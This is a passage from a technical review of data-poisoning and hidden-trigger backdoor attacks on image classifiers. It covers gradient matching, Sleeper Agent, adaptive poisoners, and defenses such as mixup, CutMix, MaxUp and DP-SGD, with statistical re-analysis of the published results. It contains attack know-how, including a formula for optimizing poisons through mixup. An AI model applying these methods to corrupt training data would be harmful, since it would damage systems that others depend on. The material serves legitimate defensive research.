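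The adaptive poisoner trained the surrogate with the trainer's augmentation, which brings its gradients closer to those of the network the trainer will build.

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) extended the earlier paper and gave some of its rates to more decimal places. The table uses the more exact figures where the two papers differ. Its last two rows show DP-SGD, a form of differentially private training that adds noise to the gradients, at two noise levels.

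| Defense | Success, poisoner unprepared | Success, poisoner prepared | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond crops and flips | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72.73% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5.26% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

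Four-way mixup blends four images instead of two. The MaxUp defense used four cutout copies of each image.

One measure of protection is how many percentage points a defense takes off the undefended rate of 90%. The poisoner's preparation reduced mixup's protection from 45 points to about 17, cutout's from 30 to about 9, and four-way mixup's from 85 to 35. Of the defenses that weakened, MaxUp lost the least, falling from about 85 points to 70. CutMix's protection rose from 15 points to 30, which needs a separate explanation.

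The title of the 2020 paper claims protection "without an accuracy tradeoff", which is nearly true of mixup, cutout and CutMix. Each lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. But four-way mixup lowered it by 4.6 points and MaxUp by 6.0, and these two worked best against an unprepared poisoner. The networks trained for only 40 epochs, and strong augmentation often needs longer training to show its benefit, so the losses might be smaller with more epochs.

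The 2021 paper also tested mixup on ImageNet, with ten trials per setting. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time without mixup, 50% with two-way mixup and 30% with four-way mixup. Mixup's effect therefore extends beyond small images, but the paper gives no ImageNet results for a poisoner who expects mixup.

Mixing also worked better against some attacks than others. Either mixup or CutMix cut the success rate of Poison Frogs, an early feature-collision attack, from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in the network's feature space, fell only from 95% to 70% under mixup and to 50% under CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues attribute the difference to this arrangement, arguing that Poison Frogs is easier to disturb because it makes each poisoned image independently.

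### Dilution and the wrong surrogate

If mixup works by diluting the poison, the poisoner can't do anything about it, so it is puzzling that retraining the surrogate helps so much. The 2020 paper draws the mixing weights at random, with every combination equally likely. A poisoned image then keeps more than half of its strength in half of all two-way mixtures, but in only one of eight four-way mixtures. On average, a perturbation of 16/255 shrinks to 8/255 in a two-way mixture and 4/255 in a four-way one. The 2021 paper describes equal weights instead of random ones, so the exact recipe is uncertain.

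Without mixing, He and colleagues measured success rates of 72.9%, 35.4% and 10.3% at these three bounds. The last two are not far from the 45% and 5% in the unprepared column, so dilution alone could almost explain mixup's success at those two bounds.

However, the prepared poisoner succeeded 72.73% and 55% of the time under the same bound and with the same dilution, so dilution evidently did less damage than the comparison suggests. One likely reason is that blending spreads a poison as well as weakening it. If the trainer makes as many four-way mixtures as there are training images, each poisoned image enters about four mixtures per pass, at a quarter of its strength on average.

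Much of the protection in the unprepared column therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the surrogate and the trainer's network. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, reach a similar conclusion about a defense of their own. They note that a poisoner who uses an ordinary surrogate computes the wrong perturbations for that defense, but that most changes to training, including a new learning rate, would have the same effect. A test with an unprepared poisoner therefore can't show whether a defense resists poison or only differs from the training the poisoner expected.

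Borgnia and colleagues theorize that mixup removes the small pockets of wrong answers on which a targeted attack depends. If it did, a better surrogate should not have helped the poisoner much, but the prepared poisoner still changed the answer for most targets under two-way mixup. The theory fits MaxUp better, since MaxUp's protection largely survived the change of surrogate. Borgnia and colleagues connect MaxUp's performance to the gradient penalty that Gong and colleagues derived, which smooths the decision boundary.

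### The comparison with noisy gradients

DP-SGD was the main alternative when Borgnia and colleagues ran these tests. At a noise level of 0.05, it almost eliminated the unprepared attack, but the prepared attack still succeeded 40% of the time, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points. At 0.01, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the defense provided only 4 points of protection, which made it practically useless.

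Attacks succeeded half as often against MaxUp as against the stronger DP-SGD setting, and accuracy was 4.4 points higher with MaxUp. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time against CutMix and 86% of the time against the weaker DP-SGD setting, with almost equal accuracy. On these figures, image mixing offers more protection than DP-SGD for a given loss of accuracy.

The comparison is not quite fair to DP-SGD, though, because it may have faced a more thorough attack. The poisoner built DP-SGD into the computation of the poison using a straight-through estimate, which computes the gradient as if an awkward operation had changed nothing. Against the augmentations, the poisoner only retrained the surrogate.

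A table in the 2021 paper skews the comparison further by listing DP-SGD at 86.25% beside four-way mixup at 5%. The mixup figure comes from the unprepared attack, but the DP-SGD figure appears to come from the prepared one, since the earlier paper gives 86% for that case and 77% for the unprepared one. When the attacks match, DP-SGD is at 77% and mixup at 5% for an unprepared poisoner, and they are at 86% and 55% for a prepared one. Four-way mixup does better in both cases, but its lead shrinks from 72 points to 31 when the poisoner is prepared, which is the case that matters more for security.

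### Why preparation seemed to backfire against CutMix

Poisoning succeeded 60% of the time when the poisoner knew about CutMix and 75% of the time when they didn't. Borgnia and colleagues think CutMix held up better than mixup against a prepared poisoner because the poisoner can't predict where the cut will fall, whereas an image blended by mixup always contains the whole perturbation.

This explanation doesn't account for the drop from 75% to 60%, because the unprepared poisoner didn't know where the cut would fall either. Cutout also covers a region at a random position, but preparing for it raised the success rate from 60% to 81.25%. An unpredictable position doesn't prevent planning in general, since a poisoner can optimize for random crops on average without knowing where each one will fall.

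CutMix may leave much of the poison intact. With the rectangle sizes and positions that the 2020 paper describes, and allowing for rectangles that run off the edge, the pasted region covers about 32% of the image on average, so a poisoned image keeps about two thirds of its perturbation, at full strength and in the right place. According to the 2021 paper, CutMix is also applied only at random during training, so the network sees uncut images too. A surrogate trained without CutMix could therefore be a reasonable stand-in for the trainer's network. One trained with CutMix might even be worse, because the poisoner computes the poison's gradients on uncut images. None of the experiments tests that idea.

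Chance is a simpler explanation. In 20 trials, 75% is 15 successes and 60% is 12. If the two attacks were equally strong, about half of such experiments would show a gap of three or more successes in either direction. The test would be somewhat more sensitive if both attacks used the same 20 targets. Even then, the strongest evidence of a difference would be three targets switching from success to failure and none switching the other way, and equally strong attacks would produce a split that lopsided one time in four.

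A poisoner who expects CutMix can make one poison designed for it and one that ignores it, train a few networks on each, and release the one that works better. The trainer should therefore plan for the higher of the two success rates, 75%, which leaves CutMix with 15 points of protection. By this measure, CutMix no longer looks better than mixup, whose higher rate is 72.73%.

### How much 20 trials can show

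Several of the published rates cannot be counts out of 20 because they aren't multiples of 5%. The simplest matching fractions are 8 out of 11 for mixup's 72.73%, 13 out of 16 for cutout's 81.25% and 1 out of 19 for MaxUp's 5.26%. Some trials may be missing from those rows, or each trial may have averaged several trained networks. With four networks per trial, cutout's rate would be 65 out of 80. But mixup's rate would need at least 11 networks in each of 20 trials, so missing trials are the likelier explanation there. The DP-SGD rates of 1%, 77% and 86% don't fit 20 single trials either.

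For $s$ successes in $n$ independent trials, with $\hat{p} = s/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true success rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The table applies it to the prepared attack, using the simplest count that fits each published rate.

| Defense | Likely count | Success rate | 95% interval |
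|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond crops and flips | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Mixup | 8 of 11 | 72.73% | 43% to 90% |
| Four-way mixup | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| Cutout | 13 of 16 | 81.25% | 57% to 93% |
| CutMix | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

MaxUp's interval lies entirely below the interval for undefended networks, so its protection against this attack is well established. Four-way mixup probably protects too, because if it did nothing, a gap as large as the one between 18 and 11 successes would appear in only about 3% of experiments. For two-way mixup and cutout, the trials can't rule out that the poisoner's preparation removed the protection completely.

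The evidence that preparation helps the poisoner is equally uneven. For four-way mixup, the rise from 1 success to 11 would happen by chance about once in 800 experiments. For two-way mixup, cutout and MaxUp, rises as large as those observed would each happen by chance at least a quarter of the time. There is good reason to expect these three rises, but none is convincing on its own. Preparation may have done nothing against MaxUp, or it may have done much more than the rise from 1 success to 4 suggests.

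The researchers knew such small samples were a problem. Liam Fowl and Jonas Geiping call 10 to 20 fixed combinations of target and poison "probably the absolute minimum" in the guide to their *data poisoning* software, which includes these mixing defenses. They note that the Schwarzschild benchmark uses 100. Detecting a true difference between 75% and 60% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance threshold, would take about 150 independent trials of each attack.

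Geiping and colleagues handled part of this better in their 2021 paper by running every experiment on the same 20 trials and reporting standard errors, including 6.71 percentage points for an undefended success rate of 90%. Using the same trials for each defense means luck in choosing targets affects the comparison less, but it doesn't make the 20 targets more representative.

### The attack that the test left out

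A larger sample would measure the same attack more precisely, but that attack may not be the strongest. Neither of Borgnia and colleagues' papers reports applying mixup or CutMix to the poison while optimizing it. Geiping and colleagues likewise describe making the poison for their adaptive attack on CutMix and MaxUp on a clean model trained with the same augmentation. For crops and flips, applying the operations during optimization had raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91.25%.

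The missing step would not be difficult to write down. For mixup, the poisoner would draw a partner image $x_j$ and a weight $\lambda$ for each poisoned image at every step, and form

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda(x_i + \Delta_i) + (1-\lambda)x_j.$$

The poison gradient would then come from the loss that the trainer will actually use,

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x},\theta), y_i\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x},\theta), y_j\big),$$

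and the poisoner would align it with the adversarial gradient as before. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the perturbation is

$$\nabla_{\Delta_i}\mathcal{B} = \lambda\,\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\,\mathcal{B}.$$

For CutMix, the mask $M$ replaces $\lambda$, so pixels under the pasted rectangle receive no gradient in that step and the rest receive the full gradient. For MaxUp, the poisoner would make four cutout copies and differentiate through the one with the highest loss. The partner images could be clean pictures from the same dataset and need not be the ones the trainer will draw, because the pattern only has to work on average over many partners.

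Whether this would succeed is an open question. The partner image changes the gradient much more than a shift of a few pixels does, so 250 optimization steps may be too few to average over the possible partners. Optimizing through a defense can even weaken an attack, as happened when Geiping and colleagues ran their own defense inside the optimization, because the poisoner could no longer find useful gradients. The same approach helped the poisoner against adversarial training, as long as the trainer's perturbations were smaller than the poisoner's.

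The adaptive rates are thus lower bounds, apart from sampling error. This matters most for MaxUp because it is the only augmentation whose rate stayed low. The 2021 paper reports that MaxUp combined with random noise of scale 16/255 stopped adaptive gradient matching completely, but this zero rate is also a lower bound. If it came from 20 trials, the true rate against the same attack could be as high as 16%.

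### Later tests of mixing

Later work doesn't appear to have closed this gap for targeted attacks. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which proposes a different defense, cites gradient matching as an adaptive attack because its poisons include cropped and flipped images. The paper does not mention a version of the attack built for image mixing.

He and colleagues tested mixup and cutout again, with 50 repetitions per setting and longer training. Their poisoner did not prepare for either augmentation.

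| Trainer's method | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Mixup | 58.4% | 65.5% |
| Cutout | 82.4% | 90.3% |

Mixup removed about 15 points here, compared with 45 in the earlier test, and cutout made the attack more successful. So even the original comparison's results for an unprepared poisoner depend on the details of training. The sharpness-aware poison's tolerance for changed weights isn't specific to mixup, but the poison still achieved 65.5% against it, close to the 72.73% that Borgnia and colleagues' prepared poisoner achieved. A poisoner may not need to guess the augmentation if the poison is generally robust.

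Work on unlearnable images has gone further, although those poisoners usually alter the whole training set. Dilution is then less of an obstacle, because a blend of two poisoned images still contains noise from both. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), mixup was generally the most effective of the augmentations tested, and it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on images with error-minimizing noise by 16.42 points. But mixup, CutMix and cutout all failed to raise accuracy for the paper's own noise, which follows a rule that links each pixel value to its neighbors.

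The rule explains some of that resistance. A small filter matched to the noise combines neighboring values so that they cancel to zero. If $w$ is the filter, $\delta$ is the noise, and $w * \delta = 0$, then $w * (\lambda\delta) = \lambda(w * \delta) = 0$ for every mixing weight $\lambda$, so the filter's response to the noise stays zero even when mixing makes the noise fainter. The poisoner here chose a pattern whose recognizable feature does not depend on its strength, rather than optimizing through mixup. It's unclear whether a targeted poison could use the same trick with 1% of the images, since it has to push the network toward one particular mistake, not just give it something easy to learn.

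*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) comes closer to the missing experiment. According to the paper, earlier methods for making such noise used only mild augmentation, and its method is the first to use strong augmentation to make availability poisons for supervised learning. The augmentations are of the kind used in contrastive learning, where a network learns to match differently altered copies of the same image. They change each image heavily but don't blend it with another.

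## Hidden-trigger backdoors and an augmentation they were not built for

Gradient matching can also plant a backdoor. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, used it to make an image classifier misclassify pictures of a chosen class whenever they carry a small colored patch, although no training image contains the patch. They built crops and flips into the poison, and 85.27% of patched test images received the poisoner's label. When the trainer used mixup, which they had not built in, the rate was still 69.75%. (The attack is unrelated to *Sleeper Agents*, a later Anthropic paper about backdoors in language models.)

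### Learning a trigger that no training image contains

In a plain backdoor attack, the poisoner adds a patch to pictures of dogs (the source class) and labels them "cat" (the target class). Anyone who looks through the training images can notice the patch and the wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) removes both signs. Its poisoner alters pictures of cats, leaves their correct labels in place and keeps the patch secret until test time.

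Most layers of a classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer chooses a class from the features alone. Let $f$ be the part of the network that computes the features, $\tilde{s}$ a patched dog and $t$ a clean picture of a cat. Saha and colleagues look for an image $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z} \; \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

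The result looks like the cat but has nearly the same features as the patched dog. If the trainer retrains only the last layer of a ready-made network, that layer learns to classify these features as "cat", so it also classifies the patched dog as "cat".

Faint noise can change a feature as much as a conspicuous patch does because it covers more of the image. If a feature is the sum of 64 pixel values, a patch that raises four of them by 160 steps each raises the feature by 640. Noise that raises all 64 by ten steps each has the same effect and stays within a bound of 16/255.

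The method depends on the features staying fixed. When Saha and colleagues retrained three layers instead of one in a two-class ImageNet test, the attack weakened, with accuracy on patched images rising from 50.4% to 64.6%. A network that starts from random weights develops its own features, which may not place the altered cat near the patched dog. In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured an average success rate of 2.67% for this attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Souri and colleagues doubled the perturbation bound to 16/255 and still got only 4.09%.

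Their own attack matches gradients instead of features. The poisoner alters the cat images so that their training gradient matches that of patched dogs labeled "cat". The network then learns to respond to the patch even though no training image contains it.

### From one target image to a class

Let $p$ be the patch and $m$ a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The adversarial loss is now an average over the source class:

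$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,\; \theta),\; y_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the distribution of source-class images and $y_t$ is the target class. The poisoner estimates the average from source-class images in the training set, then minimizes the same cosine objective as for a single target. Gradient matching worked poorly when Geiping and colleagues spread 1% of the training set over four unrelated targets. Patched dogs are probably easier to target together because they share a class and a patch.

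As before, the program takes 250 steps and sends the gradient back through random crops and flips of the poisoned images. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the poisoner alters 500 images (1% of the training set and 10% of the target class) within a bound of 16/255.

Souri and colleagues add two techniques, one of which is a way to choose the images to alter. Correctly labeled images tend to have small gradients, so the poisoner picks the 500 target-class images with the largest gradients on the clean surrogate. Chen and colleagues later addressed the same weakness by changing the objective.

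The other technique is to retrain the surrogate while making the poison. The surrogate starts out trained on clean data, but the trainer's network will learn from poisoned data, and the poison may lose its alignment as that network adapts to it. After every 50 steps, the poisoner trains the surrogate again on the dataset with the current poison in it, then continues from the new weights. If $\Delta^{(j)}$ is the poison after $j$ rounds, the procedure alternates between

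$$\theta^{(j)} \approx \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i^{(j)}, \theta), y_i\big)$$

and 50 steps that improve $\Delta$ with $\theta^{(j)}$ held fixed. This brings the poisoner closer to the two-level problem, but it still leaves out how a further change in the poison would change the weights.

Retraining makes the attack require much more computation. The surrogate goes through the data 200 times, counting the original training and four retrainings of 40 epochs each, compared with 80 times for the network under attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists demanding optimization and the need for surrogate data as typical drawbacks of clean-label attacks. A newer attack, *Checkerboard* (2026), avoids both by computing its trigger from a formula, without training a surrogate or needing access to any data.

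### Random placement as augmentation of the trigger

Souri and colleagues added the components in turn and measured the success rate on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Attack | Success rate ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom-right corner | 19.25% ± 3.01 |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% ± 4.57 |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% ± 5.78 |
| Random positions and image selection | 63.49% ± 6.13 |
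| Random positions, retraining and image selection | 85.27% ± 5.90 |

An 8 × 8 patch fits into a 32 × 32 image in 25 × 25 = 625 positions. With random placement, the poisoner averages the adversarial loss over these positions as well as over the source images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_s}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,\; \theta),\; y_t\big)\Big].$$

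Random placement applies expectation over transformation to the trigger. It is meant to prepare the trigger for test time, when the poisoner may not control exactly where a sticker appears in the camera's view. The crops and flips are for the poisoned images, which have to survive the trainer's augmentation. That augmentation never affects the trigger because the trigger isn't in the training data. Saha and colleagues had already drawn a new source image and patch position at each step of their ImageNet attack. On CIFAR-10 they kept the patch in a corner because elsewhere it could cover the whole object.

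Random placement of the patch raised the success rate by almost 15 points, whereas Chen and colleagues found that cropping and flipping the target photographs made gradient matching less successful. The two results are compatible if the patch, unlike those photographs, also moves at test time. Occlusion may also explain part of the increase, because a randomly placed patch covers the object more often than one in the corner, and an image with a hidden object is easier to misclassify.

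Retraining alone added about 25 points to the rate for random placement, and image selection alone added about 30. Together they added 51, nearly the sum, so they seem to correct different weaknesses. Retraining also helped more than using extra surrogates. One surrogate with retraining reached 85.27%, compared with 74.81% for four without retraining and 88.45% for four with it.

Every attack in the table uses crops and flips in the optimization, so the comparison doesn't show how much these augmentations contribute to this backdoor. The best evidence that they help is still Geiping and colleagues' experiment with single targets.

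The backdoor is hard to notice from ordinary test results. Average accuracy on clean images was 92.16% after poisoning and 92.31% without it. Accuracy on unpatched images of the source class fell by less than a percentage point, but the network classified only 12.96% of them correctly once the patch was added. The attack needs a fairly large number of altered images and a fairly large bound on the changes to each one. Its success rate fell to 24.71% with 50 altered images instead of 500, and to 37.32% with 500 images and a bound of 8/255.

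### Unknown networks and ImageNet

A poisoner who doesn't know the trainer's network has to hope that the poison transfers to it. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for three network designs the trainer might use.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the trainer's design, retrained | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
| One ResNet-18, retrained | 85.27% | 29.10% | 31.96% |
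| Four networks, trainer's design excluded | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, trainer's design included | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

Poisons from a retrained ResNet-18 were less than half as successful on the other designs. Poisons from four surrogates of two other designs transferred better, even without retraining. Retraining prepares the poison for a network that learns from poisoned data, but not for a network of a different design. To attack different designs, the poisoner needs varied surrogates, as Schwarzschild and colleagues' results for single targets also suggested.

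On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 16/255 and used a patch that covered 1.79% of the image. The attack succeeded on 44% of patched images with ResNet-18 and 41% with MobileNet-V2. A random guess would give the poisoner's label about 0.1% of the time. Without retraining, the ResNet-18 rate was 22%. Each figure is an average of only four runs, with standard errors of 3 to 7 points.

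On clean ImageNet pictures, the poisoned ResNet-18 was 67.84% accurate and the clean one 69.76%, a larger gap than on CIFAR-10. The poison may not be the cause, because the two were probably trained differently. The clean figure matches the published accuracy of the pretrained network that Souri and colleagues took from the torchvision software library as their starting surrogate.

### Mixup beside the other defenses

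Souri and colleagues made the poison in the usual way and tested it on CIFAR-10 against mixup and a range of other defenses.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond crops and flips | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.11% | 92.26% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 5 epochs | 70.72% | 87.53% |
| Mixup | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| STRIP | 62.68% | 92.23% |
| Adversarial training, radius 4/255 | 52.83% | 88.63% |
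| Adversarial neuron pruning, threshold 0.05 | 51.03% | 80.05% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| DP-SGD | 13.14% | 70.00% |

Mixup took 15.5 points off the success rate and one point off accuracy. Even the drop in success is uncertain. The standard errors are 5.90 points without mixup and 10.77 with it, and if the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

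$$\sqrt{5.90^2 + 10.77^2} \approx 12.3.$$

A 15.5-point gap could easily arise by chance. The approximate 95% interval runs from a 9-point increase in attack success to a 40-point decrease.

The two defenses that worked best, DP-SGD and activation clustering, lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Activation clustering removes training images whose internal responses in the network form unusual groups. Souri and colleagues conclude that defenses strong enough to weaken the attack are unattractive in practice. Spectral signatures, which removes a preset number of images with outlying features, is a partial exception. It lowered the attack's success rate by 48 points and accuracy by 2.4, but the remaining 37% success rate is still a serious problem. The filter is also unreliable across attacks. When Borgnia and colleagues tried it on Saha and colleagues' backdoor, the attack succeeded 65% of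 the time, compared with 60% without the filter.

At test time, STRIP blends each incoming image with others and rejects the image if the network's predictions stay unusually confident. This lowered the attack's success more than mixup did and left the network's accuracy almost unchanged, but STRIP may also reject clean images. Neural Cleanse is designed to reconstruct a trigger from the trained network, but it did not flag the backdoored class in any run.

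Anti-backdoor learning makes the network unlearn suspicious training examples, and neuron pruning removes neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Stronger settings of either defense mostly damaged the classifier. Pruning eventually lowered the attack's success rate to 3.35%, but left accuracy at 16.56%.

### How far preparation for crops and flips carries over

Souri and colleagues used flips and crops as data augmentation, and they don't describe adding mixup when making the poison. The 69.75% rate therefore comes from a poison prepared for simple augmentation but tested against mixup. Mixup had a much greater effect on the older hidden-trigger backdoor. Borgnia and colleagues found that it cut that attack's success rate from 60% to 20%. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original experiments with the attack used no data augmentation.

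One explanation is that a pattern made to survive many crops and flips is less fragile overall. But the attacks also differ in other ways, including whether they imitate features or gradients. Ordinary gradient matching normally has crops and flips built in too, yet mixup removed half of its success in Borgnia and colleagues' test and a fifth in He and colleagues'. Mixup removed just under a fifth of Sleeper Agent's success. Preparation for crops and flips therefore can't be the only factor. The length of training may be another, since the networks trained for 40 epochs in the test where mixup worked best and for 80 or 160 in the other two. A direct test would be to make the same backdoor with and without crops and flips, then train networks on each version with mixup.

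As with single targets, dilution doesn't explain the result well. Sleeper Agent succeeded almost twice as often under mixup as with half the perturbation bound.

A poisoner who expected mixup could probably do better than 69.75%, just as preparation helped Borgnia and colleagues' poisoner with ordinary gradient matching. Sleeper Agent already retrains its surrogate four times, so the poisoner would only have to turn mixup on during those runs. The other defenses in the table also faced an unprepared poisoner, so the attack's success rates against them are lower bounds too.

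The table has no result for CutMix, which did better than mixup in Borgnia and colleagues' backdoor tests. When the poisoner pasted a visible patch onto 10% of the target class, the attack's success rate was 45.6% without mixing, 23.9% with mixup and 7% with CutMix. CutMix also lowered the success rate of the older hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 10%. The training images in that attack contain no patch, so CutMix can't have worked by damaging one. It may have worked because it trains the network on images with pasted rectangles and gives small rectangles little weight in the label. A rectangle the size of Sleeper Agent's CIFAR-10 patch would count for only 6.25% of the label. A network trained this way may respond less to a small patch at test time, however the poisoner taught it the trigger.

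### Class pairs and training settings

The success rate varied widely between runs, each of which used a different random pair of source and target classes. Souri and colleagues repeated the main test with a new random patch in each of 24 runs and got an average of 82.05%, with a standard error of 5.80 points. The standard deviation between runs was therefore $5.80 \times \sqrt{24} \approx 28$ points. In some runs the network misclassified nearly all patched images, and in others only a small share. Souri and colleagues attribute part of this variation to the objects in the pictures, since a large object can dominate the image despite the patch.

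Schwarzschild and colleagues had already found that success depends heavily on the class pair, and that some earlier papers reported results for only one or a few pairs. Choosing pairs at random makes the average fairer to compare, but a defense test then needs many runs. The mixup result must rest on 19 runs or fewer, compared with 24 for the random-patch test, because rates between 0 and 100% that average 69.75% can't have a standard error as large as 10.77 with more runs. As with single targets, the average can also overstate the protection if the poisoner can choose a vulnerable pair.

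Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), an outside team, found that ordinary training settings can matter even more. In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, they used the official Sleeper Agent code to make 24 poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets for ResNet32, a different network from the one in the main test. With the original training settings, the attack succeeded 49.1% of the time. They report ±38.3 as the standard error, but 24 rates between 0 and 100% can't have a standard error above about 10.4. The figure must be the standard deviation, which would make the standard error about 8 points and the variation between runs even wider than in the original experiments.

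Jin and colleagues then trained the same network on the same poisoned datasets with the settings from their own experiments. The success rate fell to 4.5% with no defense, close to the 3.0% they measured after removing every poisoned image. Clean accuracy was between 89% and 90% in both cases. They attribute the drop to the difference in training settings, which had a far larger effect than mixup did in Souri and colleagues' test. This weakens the claim that the poisoner doesn't need to know anything about how the trainer will train. But changing the settings isn't a dependable defense, because a poisoner who learned or guessed the new ones could retrain the surrogate with them.

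The defense that Jin and colleagues propose, which the poisoner had not prepared for either, also worked under the original settings. It divides the training set into groups such that training on one group doesn't improve performance on the others. This tends to separate poisoned images from clean ones, and the defense then discards the groups that appear poisoned. It reduced the attack's success rate from 49.1% to 14.1%, with a clean accuracy of 87.5%.

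## Defenses that adaptive attacks failed to break

In Borgnia and colleagues' tests, an adaptive attack still succeeded 20% of the time against MaxUp with cutout, the most resistant augmentation. Two other defenses appeared to do better. Geiping and colleagues trained networks on poisons created during training, and an adaptive attack failed in all 20 trials. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, added two kinds of noise to every training image and concluded that adaptive attacks could not succeed. But neither experiment rules out the possibility that the attacks failed because they were weak.

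### Training on poisons made for the current network

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs each image to raise the network's loss, then trains on the result with the correct label. Geiping and colleagues replace these perturbations with a small poisoning attack inside every training batch. The program works as follows:

1. It draws 128 images and randomly puts about three quarters of them in a poison group and the rest in a target group.
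2. It takes the most common label in the poison group and uses it as the wrong label for the targets.
3. It runs five steps of gradient matching, altering the poison group so that training on it would push the network toward the wrong label.
4. It combines the two groups, gives every image its correct label and updates the network.

If $p$ is the poison group, $t$ the target group and $\Delta_i$ the perturbations from step 3, the update lowers

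$$\sum_{i \in p} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta), y_i\big) + \sum_{j \in t} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_j, \theta), y_j\big).$$

The network therefore trains on the poisons together with the images they are meant to affect, and learns to classify both correctly. The trainer doesn't know the real target, so the program uses random ones. Five steps can be enough because the trainer attacks the network's current weights, whereas a real poisoner has to work with a surrogate.

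The augmentations mixup and CutMix are special cases of this procedure. In mixup, the simulated attack overlays a faint copy of the target on a training image, and in CutMix it pastes in a patch from another image.

### The adaptive test

Geiping and colleagues gave the poisoner a surrogate model trained with the same defense and settings as the trainer's model. The poisoner then optimized the poison for 240 steps, using crops and flips, and altered 1% of CIFAR-10 within a bound of 16/255.

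The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 0%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32%. Training took 4 hours and 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes. With only 20 trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 16%.

The researchers also tried other attacks, including some on networks that the trainer only partly retrains. The last column shows what happened when the trainer practiced against gradient matching but the poisoner used a different attack.

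| Attack | Layers retrained | Undefended | Practice against same attack | Practice against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 8.33% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
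| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last only | 55.59% | 24.78% | 3.32% |

Bullseye Polytope arranges poisons around the target in feature space so that the target lies near their center. The tests in which the trainer started from a pretrained network were demanding because the poisoner knew that network's exact weights. The MetaPoison test was easier to pass because the researchers had downloaded ready-made poisons, so the poisoner hadn't prepared for the defense.

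Training against gradient matching also protected well against other attacks that make faint changes to whole images, with some exceptions. In a separate test, Convex Polytope still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 90%. Judging by the standard errors, that test probably had only about ten trials.

Defensive training carried over less well between different kinds of visible patch. Geiping and colleagues planted backdoors by putting a small patch on 5% of the training images. Defensive training with patches of random noise reduced the success of a noise trigger from 69.89% to 29.77%, but that of a logo only from 79.68% to 66.06%. CutMix, a standard augmentation that pastes in patches from other training images, did better against both, reducing their success to about 26% with almost no loss of accuracy.

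### When the poisoner's optimization fails

Geiping and colleagues also tried a more thorough adaptation. At every step of making the poison, the poisoner ran the trainer's simulated attack on the poisoned images, much as an earlier poisoner had cropped and flipped its images. This weakened the attack. The researchers attribute the result to gradient masking, in which a defense deprives the attacker of useful gradients without necessarily removing the weakness the attacker is looking for.

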